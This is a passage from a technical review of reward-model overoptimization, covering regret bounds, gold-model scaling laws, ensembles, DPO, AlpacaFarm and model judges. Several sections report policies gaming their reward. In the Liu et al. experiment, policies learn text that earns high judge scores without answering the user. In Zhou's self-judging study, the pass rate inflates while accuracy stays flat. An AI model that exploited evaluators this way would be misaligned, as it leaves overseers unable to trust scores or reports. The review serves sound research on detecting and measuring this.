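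The same paper proposes a selection rule that applies the chi-squared penalty when the model answers, without retraining. It shows that the rule's regret matches the e√C limit up to a constant, and the guarantee doesn't deteriorate as n grows. The researchers tested the rule on problems with an answer key, so they could measure the true reward directly, at least for correctness. In one test, a small model, Phi-3-Mini, answered school math problems from GSM8K. When the weakest of four reward models chose among 8,192 answers, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the new rule raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. The comparison somewhat favors the new rule, because the researchers used its best β but kept n for best-of-n fixed at a very large value.

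These results also explain why a KL penalty gives so little protection against rare, enormous errors. If the starting policy gives a response once in 100 million draws and a second policy gives it 1% of the time, the KL divergence between them is only about 0.13 nats, but the coverage coefficient is about 10,000. With e = 0.1, the average error under the second policy can then be as large as 10. That would happen if the reward model overrated this one response by 1,000 and made no other errors, because the starting policy gives the response so rarely that e would still be only 0.1.

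Kwa and colleagues proved an extreme case of this mechanism, in which heavy-tailed errors let a policy earn an unlimited training reward at almost no KL divergence. But they also proved that if the errors have light tails, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy's true reward grow without limit. The extreme failure requires rewards with no upper bound, which is one reason the regret theorems assume a bounded range. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't make an error of 1,000, but it can still make the kind of error in the best-of-64 example.

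The chi-squared penalty works better here because it limits the coverage coefficient. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely, so C is at most 11, and a judge with an average error of 0.1 can distort the estimated reward by at most about 0.33. However, the same penalty also stops the policy from moving far toward rare responses that really are excellent.

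### When no single reward fits the labels

The theorems assume that some reward r* generated the labels. No finite r* can produce a judge that always returns the same verdict on a pair, because under the Bradley-Terry model a probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. No r* at all can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the responses equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. If the data contain only the pairs A–B and B–C, the fit ranks A first and predicts that it will beat C 80% of the time, although it wins only a third of the time. If they contain only B–C and C–A, the fit ranks B first. The reward maximized in the theorems therefore depends on which pairs were collected.

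One alternative is to drop rewards and look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent, known as the minimax winner. In the cyclic example, it gives each of the three responses a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any rival. But learning such a policy requires broader data coverage. Huang and colleagues constructed two sets of preferences that no algorithm can reliably distinguish using the data, even though the data cover a minimax winner well in both cases. The learned policy's average shortfall in at least one of the two cases stays above a modest fixed amount, equivalent to a rival that wins about 53% of comparisons, whatever the algorithm and however large n is. To know that nothing beats a policy, the learner needs information about its potential rivals, including those the data don't cover. If the data cover a strong rival to every policy, an iterated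 version of their method comes close to the minimax winner as n grows.

A panel of labelers can produce cycles even if every member is consistent. If one labeler ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, the pooled labels form the cycle described above.

The fitted reward can also differ from the panel's average reward when members care about a choice to different degrees. Suppose that for three quarters of a panel, response A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and for the remaining quarter it is 5 lower, perhaps because A contains advice that would harm them. Members of the first group choose A 73% of the time, and members of the second group almost never do. A wins 55% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.20, while the panel's average reward puts it behind by 0.50. A pairwise vote doesn't record how strongly a member objects,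 so a minority's large loss counts for little more than a small one. A regret theorem applied to these labels would guarantee a policy that gives A. Whether that is the right policy depends on how the designers want to weigh the two groups, which they have to decide before r* is defined.

### What the guarantee is still good for

The theorems are still useful as statements about a named labeler, because they show which methods make good use of a given set of labels. For example, Zhu and colleagues studied labelers who rank several responses at once. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on such rankings after its developers split each one into pairs. Zhu and colleagues proved that splitting the rankings works, but that fitting them whole gives more precise estimates when there are plenty of data. The result holds whether a person or a judge provides the rankings, as long as the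 rankings follow the assumed model.

The theorems also help to diagnose a model that got worse during training. The cause can be sparse data, which lets the fitted reward depart from the labeler's preferences, or it can be the preferences themselves. New verdicts from the same labeler can show which. If the labeler also dislikes the new responses, the fitted reward was the cause, and more comparisons or a more pessimistic method should help. If the labeler likes them but an answer key shows that they are wrong, more labels from the same source will reinforce the problem.

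The experiments in these papers rarely measure the quantity that the theorems bound. Huang and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons, so r* was the labelers' reward, but they measured success by win rates with GPT-4o as the judge. After one pass through the data with an ordinary penalty (β = 0.05), the chi-squared method won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, which is well within the margin of error. After four passes with a tenth of the penalty, the chi-squared method won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. GPT-4o could produce the second gap by mistake only if its preferences were almost the reverse of the labelers', so that gap is good evidence that the chi-squared method prevents a collapse.

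Liu and colleagues' main comparison is harder to interpret. GPT-4 preferred their model to one trained with DPO in 56% of 150 comparisons, with a standard error of about four points, so the gap could be due to chance. It could also come from a modest difference between GPT-4's reward and r*, which the regret theorem doesn't cover.

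## Experiments that define a reward model as the truth

An experimenter who chooses r* can measure it on every response, which the researchers who tested those theorems could not do. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model as r*, and later experiments on overoptimization have largely followed their design.

### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's prompts and models. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on human preferences. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same instruction, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each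 proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gold score is scaled so that the starting policy scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Roughly, α measures how fast the policy improves at first, and β measures how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement. Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the proxy's size and training data.

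The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. It would return to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. Few results in this field have passed such a test. However, the extrapolation was shorter than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw, an infinite slope at the start of training, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted or extrapolated less well. They found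 no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. A larger policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization because it started from a higher score. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, with almost the same gap between the proxy and gold scores.

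Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not raise the gold score. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold curve, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran all their other experiments without a penalty.

### Why the gold score falls

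Selection on noise alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, the regression described earlier implies that the gold score rises by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each point the proxy score gains. That fraction is always positive, so the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then makes answers longer than is helpful. They link this failure to β, and the loss from noise to the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score. This is an interpretation of the curves, since the experiment didn't vary the two causes separately. Heavy-tailed noise could also make the gold score fall, but if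 the noise is independent of quality, it can only lower the score to the starting policy's level.

### What is true by construction

The gold model and the proxies use the same GPT-3 architecture, similar pretraining and the same kind of prompts, so the proxies are well suited to imitating the gold model. Its labels are also easier to learn from than people's, because they all come from one deterministic function and contain no mistakes, cycles or disagreements. The setup does not guarantee a gap between proxy and gold scores, so it is a real finding that a proxy trained on 90,000 of these labels still diverges from the gold model under optimization.

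The experiment can't measure how far the gold model is from the true reward. The proxy's total error has two parts:

proxy − true reward = (proxy − gold) + (gold − true reward)

The results show only the proxy's error relative to the gold model. The gold model's own error reaches the proxy through the labels and is also present in the evaluation, so any growth in this shared error raises the gold score. The gold score can therefore peak after the true reward does. The gold score is flat at its peak, so if the gold model's error is still growing there, the true reward is already falling.

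An appendix to the paper lists the answers that best-of-n chose, using a 12-million-parameter proxy, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, it chose "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it chose a confused sentence about tornadoes with a proxy score of 0.90, which the gold model correctly scored low, at −0.34. At n = 30,000, it chose a definition of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. This answer has a gold score of 0.55, the highest on the list, so by the experiment's standard it is better than "A sponge".

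Retraining reduces only the first part of the error. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of splitting a run into k stages, each with a new proxy trained on fresh gold labels. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The fresh labels still come from the gold model at every stage. They name the mismatch between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work. They also caution that the results may not transfer to real settings because reward models' errors may be substantially correlated.

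### The curve that people labeled

Another possible objection is that the gold score might fall only because the gold model is unreliable on unfamiliar text, since a heavily optimized policy produces text unlike anything the gold model saw in training. The best evidence against this comes from a study that predates the synthetic experiment. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of varying strength against a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

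Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preference for the summaries fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. One of the most heavily optimized policies had a KL divergence of about 250 nats, compared with 14 to 18 for the policies in the main results.

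The human curve therefore rises and falls like the synthetic one, without a gold network. It covers only one task and one reward model, and the researchers fitted no formula to it, so it supports the shape of Gao and colleagues' curve but not their equations. It also shares the synthetic design's main limitation, because it shows a reward model departing from its labelers but not how far the labelers were from the true reward.

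Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning as similar in quality when the two methods reached the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved much further in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues similarly found, using their gold model, that the two methods look far more alike at equal proxy scores than at equal KL divergence. A KL divergence of 10 nats therefore represents a different amount of optimization for each method.

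### Ensembles and noisy labels

The design makes it easy to test remedies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* to test whether several proxies are harder to exploit than one. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same labels with different random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

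Disagreement rates among human annotators are often around 25%, so the researchers also flipped that share of the gold model's labels at random in half of the experiments. When they reproduced Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results with clean labels, they had trouble seeing any overoptimization, even at n = 12,500, so they used noisy labels to bring it out. An experiment with error-free labels may therefore make a proxy look safer than it would be if people had labeled the data.

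Ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final best-of-n gold score over that of a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. Without an ensemble, preventing it required a KL penalty 20 times as strong, and the final gold score was notably lower.

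These are good results against the proxy's own errors, which differ somewhat from seed to seed and so show up as disagreement. But any consistent error in the gold model reaches all five proxies through the labels, so disagreement among them can't reveal it. Random flips don't reproduce such an error, because they don't favor any particular kind of response.

The paper also reports win rates for the ensembles, such as 63% against single proxies in reinforcement learning with noisy labels and the disagreement penalty. The researchers calculated these by comparing gold scores, so the win rates are the same evidence in another form.

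Sample answers show that the gold score can miss factual errors. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained against a single proxy repeated that Seattle-Tacoma was "a major hub" until it ran out of space. The policy trained with the disagreement penalty wrote a varied, readable paragraph that placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south, so the repetitive answer, which put it 10 miles from the center, was much more accurate. Coste and colleagues describe the ensembles' answers as strong, which fits their fluency but not the accuracy of this one.

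Gold models are more dependable on gross failures. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, used a similar set-up and give an example in which a heavily optimized policy was asked for a company that gives back to its community. Its reply was largely the words "ensure", "quality" and "compliance" repeated. The proxy scored it 7.1 and the gold model −0.9, and any reader would agree with the lower score. The paper estimates how uncertain a proxy is about each response and subtracts a penalty for that uncertainty, which reduced overoptimization in best-of-n. This method can be combined with an ensemble, and the paper cites earlier evidence that a policy can exploit all the members of an ensemble at once.

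### Newer models

Coste and colleagues had already used different model families, building their gold model on Meta's LLaMA and their proxies on the open Pythia models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also uses different families, at a larger scale. Its gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, has more than ten times as many parameters as the original gold model, and its proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Its datasets range from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt, so the smallest covers two prompts and the largest 1,000.

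The paper proposes a different, "square-root-logarithmic" formula and reports that it fits well across proxy sizes, label noise levels and optimization methods, whereas Gao and colleagues needed a separate formula for each method. Regular scaling under a gold model therefore isn't unique to GPT-3, but the exact equation is still unsettled. Researchers have also fitted the original law to GPT-4 win rates, using a model judge in place of the gold model.

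### Predicting overoptimization in advance

Researchers would like to predict how easy a reward model is to exploit by testing it on fixed responses, because a full optimization run takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, and found weak evidence for this. Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

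*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for reward models that write out their verdicts as text. Judged by its learned gold model, reward models that reasoned before answering did better on fixed tests than those that only gave an answer, but usually did worse once a policy was trained against them. Partly trained reward models sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones, and making the reward model larger kept helping even when it was already bigger than the policy. All of these comparisons depend on the gold model, so if a proxy is right where the gold model is wrong, the difference counts as the proxy's error.

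Mathematics offers a way around this, because researchers can check the gold model against an answer key. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 existing reward models on 500 competition-style problems. None had been trained on the gold model's labels, so the gold model was no longer both labeler and reference evaluator. For each reward model, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted Gao and colleagues' parabola to both the proxy score and the reference score. They defined the degree of overoptimization, γ, as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the reference curve. They calculated γ twice, once with a gold reward model as the reference and once with the answer key.

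They then asked which kinds of benchmark predict γ. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ across the 14 reward models that a benchmark's scores account for. The policy in these results is a mathematics model based on Mistral 7B.

| Correct responses | Wrong responses | r² with answer key | r² with gold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 model without preference training | 0.03 | 0.02 |
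| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restylings of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The first row shows the design of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and it predicts almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often separate correct solutions from wrong ones by length or style. Predictions improved when the correct and wrong responses looked alike and came from many models.

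The last two columns are a rare direct test of a gold model. It ranked the benchmark designs much as the answer key did, though with lower values of r². With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the two references differed by at most 0.006 on all 16 designs. But the researchers chose this gold model because it was the best at picking answers from 64 samples, on a task where correctness can be checked. Open-ended requests have no answer key to help choose a gold model, and these results don't show how good an unchecked one would be.

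γ also predicted how well policies performed after optimization. Part of this is built in, because best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems is one point on the curve from which γ is calculated. The results for reinforcement learning, where r² was above 0.7, are a better test. Kim and colleagues caution against designing benchmarks purely to match γ. One design with an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for performance after reinforcement learning, while another reached 0.83. With only 14 reward models, a difference of that size could easily be chance. There is a plausible reason for it, however: the designs that predicted γ best gave credit only when every correct response outscored every wrong one. That suits best-of-n, which uses only the top-scoring response, but reinforcement learning also learns from the scores of all the others.

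## Experiments that take a frontier model's verdict as the truth

A gold reward model suits experiments in which researchers generate their own labels. Researchers who train on preferences collected from people have no such model, and paying people to score every checkpoint is expensive. Instead, they often have a frontier language model compare the outputs and treat the resulting win rate as the gold score.

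Replacing the gold model with a frontier model judge changes what a falling score means. Gao and colleagues' gold model had also labeled the training data, so a fall in its score meant that the policy was doing worse by the standard used to label that data. When people label the data and a model judge scores the policy, the score can also fall because the judge and the labelers apply different standards.

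### GPT-4 in place of the gold model

DPO trains no separate reward model, so it wasn't obvious that it would overoptimize in the way Gao and colleagues had described. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three methods calculate a margin m for each training pair, which is β times the log of how much more likely training has made the preferred response relative to the rejected one. They differ in what they do with it:

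DPO: loss = −log σ(m)

SLiC: loss = max(0, 1 − m)

IPO: loss = (m − 1)²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC's loss reaches zero at a margin of 1 and stays there. IPO's loss rises again beyond 1, which pulls back a policy that has separated the two responses too far. Even a margin of 1 can be a large change. If β is 0.1, the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of about 22,000 since the start.

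The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose penalties, most models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training lowered the win rate while the divergence kept increasing. The smallest models overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly overoptimized.

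Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well, and their best-of-n formula has that form. The GPT-4 results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better.

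There are good reasons to think the summaries really did get worse. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers saw a similar rise and fall on the same task. Rafailov and colleagues reproduced a likely cause without any judge. They trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences, and all three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences that weren't in the data. However, the location of the peak in the curves depends on GPT-4's verdicts, and people might place it earlier or later. The paper that introduced DPO compared GPT-4's verdicts on such summaries with people's, but for other policies.

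No one could have located the peak from the training statistics either. Within each model size, win rate had no clear relation to training loss or to how often the policy's implied reward ranked the preferred response first.

### A curve that doesn't turn down

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, had already found that overoptimization can disappear when the evaluator changes. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and collected preferences between pairs of its answers to 10,000 instructions. The labels came from three sources:

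- crowdworkers;
- a simulated pool of 13 annotators, built from different prompts to three OpenAI models, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random;
- a single GPT-4 prompt, set to give deterministic verdicts.

For each source of labels, the researchers trained a reward model and optimized against it with reinforcement learning, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on the answers that best-of-n selects. They measured win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The source that labeled a policy's training data, whether people, the pool or the GPT-4 prompt, also scored that policy, though the pool scored without the flips.

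Win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued when people or the noisy pool did the judging, but they kept rising when the judge was the single GPT-4 prompt. GPT-4 also scored best-of-1024 well above reinforcement learning, which differs sharply from the human results.

The GPT-4 prompt agreed with people at least as often as the pool did. The pool matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. GPT-4 was also more consistent than either people or the pool: a new GPT-4 annotation differed from the majority of three others by GPT-4 10% of the time, while the equivalent rate was 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool.

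A further best-of-n test suggested that the random flips were the main cause of the overoptimization. There was none with the unflipped pool, but it appeared when flips were added to GPT-4's labels. Random flips don't favor either response, so with unlimited data a reward model would learn the same ranking from the noisy pool as from the clean one. But flipping a quarter of the labels halves the better response's lead in the data, and a reward model then needs at least four times as many comparisons to estimate that lead with the same relative precision. With only 10,000 pairs, the reward model makes more errors of its own, and the policy can exploit them.

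As these experiments define it, overoptimization therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the policy. A reward model can easily imitate a deterministic judge. Once the imitation is close, changes that raise the reward model's score tend to raise the judge's score too, even when they exploit a mistake that the judge makes consistently. A curve that never turns down may mean only that the reward model has learned GPT-4's preferences well. Dubois and colleagues themselves say it is false to conclude that these methods can be optimized for so long.

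The agreement between the human and simulated curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tuned the simulation to produce it. They tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% as the lowest that caused overoptimization. The human curve doesn't depend on that choice, but it has only about three settings for each method, and each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points.

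The most informative comparison is one in which people judged policies trained on simulated labels.

| Policy | Win rate as judged by people |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning on the noisy pool's labels | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning on GPT-4's labels | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 55% |

Reinforcement learning on the pool's labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when the pool itself was the judge, but people saw no measurable improvement. They did see a gain from training on GPT-4's labels, a little over half as large as the one from human labels. However, people judged only one GPT-4-trained policy, from an early stage of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have seen a decline later.

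AlpacaFarm is intended for a more modest use, ranking training methods cheaply before running the best ones on human data. Six models, each trained and scored once in simulation and once with people, came out in the same order except for one adjacent pair. However, where a method used preferences, people scored a version retrained on human labels, not the one trained in simulation. The result therefore supports using a simulator to choose a method, but not using its win rate to measure the quality of a policy.

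### A frontier judge that trains smaller judges

Even if a policy's win rate under a frontier judge keeps rising, someone still has to read its responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, in an experiment modeled on Gao and colleagues' design. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning against these smaller judges, then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

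Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of these had learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores.

When the judges scored directly, most policies ended up with the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while the gold judge's score dropped sharply. With larger judges, the gold judge's score peaked higher and dropped later, but it dropped even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty didn't help at any of the four strengths tried.

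With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's score instead rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly to a high level and stayed there. If the gold judge's score were the true reward, these judges would be a solution to overoptimization.

The researchers then read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to write text that scored highly without doing what the user had asked. In the Llama-based policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found the same pattern across 100 examples. The gold judge's instructions already called for very low scores for responses crafted to raise their own score. The researchers rewrote those instructions several times with this pattern in mind, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

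Ordinary tests of the smaller judges did not reveal the problem beforehand. The table shows how closely some of them agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of 738 examples, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's score for the policies, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Low |
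| 14B, direct score, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with written criteria had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained against it collapsed, while policies trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had the lowest agreement, scored highly. The two groups of judges differed in their access to the gold judge's reasoning. That reasoning had to be extensive, since judges that imitated shorter versions gave weaker results under the gold judge. Size also mattered. Policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got worse, though less so than those trained against its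 direct-scoring counterpart.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical. But the result could also mean that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning learns its errors too, so a policy that exploits those errors gets high scores from both. A judge trained only on the gold judge's scores makes many errors of its own, and the gold judge gives low scores to a policy that exploits them. In the shared-error model, better imitation removes the separate error a and leaves S as the easiest thing to exploit. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but the explanation accounts for a gold score that rises while the responses become useless.

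The policies also did well on Arena-Hard v2.0, a public benchmark. It differs from the training set-up in that it uses other prompts, compares pairs of responses and, in this case, had GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives scores for two policies built on Llama-3.1-8B and for some much stronger models.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
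| Llama policy, trained against a judge that scores single responses | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

These figures include the benchmark's correction for style. Without the correction, the policy trained on pairwise comparisons scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of all 28 models it was compared with. The researchers found that this policy, too, got its scores by writing text aimed at the judge. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated a small model that had stopped giving useful answers above itself in creative writing.

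The transfer to GPT-4.1 is striking but has limits. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share more weaknesses than two unrelated judges would. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 over Arena-Hard's other default judge, Google's Gemini 2.5, because GPT-4.1's versions are easier to reproduce. The policies built on the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark. The researchers also ran no human win-rate study, although the failure was obvious enough to find by reading the responses.

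This experiment gives more reason to distrust rising scores than falling ones. gpt-oss-120b marked down the policies that had exploited the direct-scoring judges, but it failed to detect a policy that had learned from a close imitation of it to produce answers it would overrate. The early gains that Rafailov and colleagues measured are less exposed to this problem, because their policies learned from human labels and never from GPT-4. Those policies could still have exploited errors that GPT-4 shares with people, such as a preference for longer summaries.

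### Win rates beside benchmark scores

An easy precaution is to report a second measure that doesn't come from the judge. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a study of online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses during training and a judge labels them. They tested whether choosing the most informative pairs for labeling works better than choosing pairs at random. For each policy, they reported both its win rate against the starting model, according to the judge that had labeled its data, and its average accuracy on seven standard multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks.

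The two measures often gave different results. The worst cases involved DeBERTa, a small reward model included as a deliberately weak judge. DeBERTa often judged policies trained on its labels the winner in more than 90% of comparisons, while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on randomly chosen pairs, accuracy fell by 12 points on average but varied greatly between runs (the standard deviation was 14), because some runs collapsed and others didn't. Selecting pairs for their information value prevented most of this loss for Gemma, but it made little difference for the stronger models and took about 20 times as long per update.

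Stronger judges produced more moderate results, but win rate and accuracy still favored different methods. With GPT-5-mini as the judge in the harmlessness tests, random selection gave higher win rates for every model, while informative selection preserved accuracy better. If a paper had reported only one measure, its recommendation would have depended on which one. Oh and colleagues conclude that neither method dominates, though the extra cost of informative selection is hard to justify.

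The benchmarks don't measure the true reward either. They test knowledge and common sense, so a model could become more harmless, as its designers intended, and lose a little accuracy. They also score the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed answers, not its written replies. A large drop in accuracy is strong evidence that training has damaged the model, whatever its win rate. Stable accuracy is much weaker evidence that a high win rate reflects a real improvement, because the model's written replies could get worse while it kept its knowledge of the listed answers.

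## Experiments that check a judge against known answers

The benchmarks that Oh and colleagues reported alongside win rates tested different skills from the ones in training. Questions with known answers allow a closer check. Researchers train a policy on a judge's reward, keep the answer key out of both the judge's prompt and the reward, and use the key only to mark the same responses that the judge has scored. The key shares almost none of the judge's errors, so if the judge's score rises without a rise in accuracy, the score has become inflated.

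When a judge accepts or rejects each answer, the gap between its pass rate and the true accuracy has a simple form:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Only wrong answers can inflate the pass rate, so the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. The judge can overrate a policy that is right 90% of the time by at most 10 percentage points, and one that is right 20% of the time by at most 80.

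### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, applied this design to a model that judges itself. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, then judged them without the answer key. Zhou used DPO to train the model on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. After two rounds, Zhou graded the model's answers to all 1,319 test questions. Zhou repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

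During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the policy's accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge accepted about 96% of right answers before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The judge had already overrated the untrained policy by 51 points, so training caused only part of the final 74-point gap.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which left room for errors. With reasoning on, accuracy started at 84% on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge slightly underrated it.

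In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy no longer grew, so the inflation came from optimizing the judge's verdict. But accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so the flat accuracy under the judge is partly due to a short training recipe that taught the model little under any reward. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, only three of five runs showed inflation.

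### Whether other judges accept the same errors

A policy might have learned the quirks of its own judge. To test this, Zhou had other models judge the same answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
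| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

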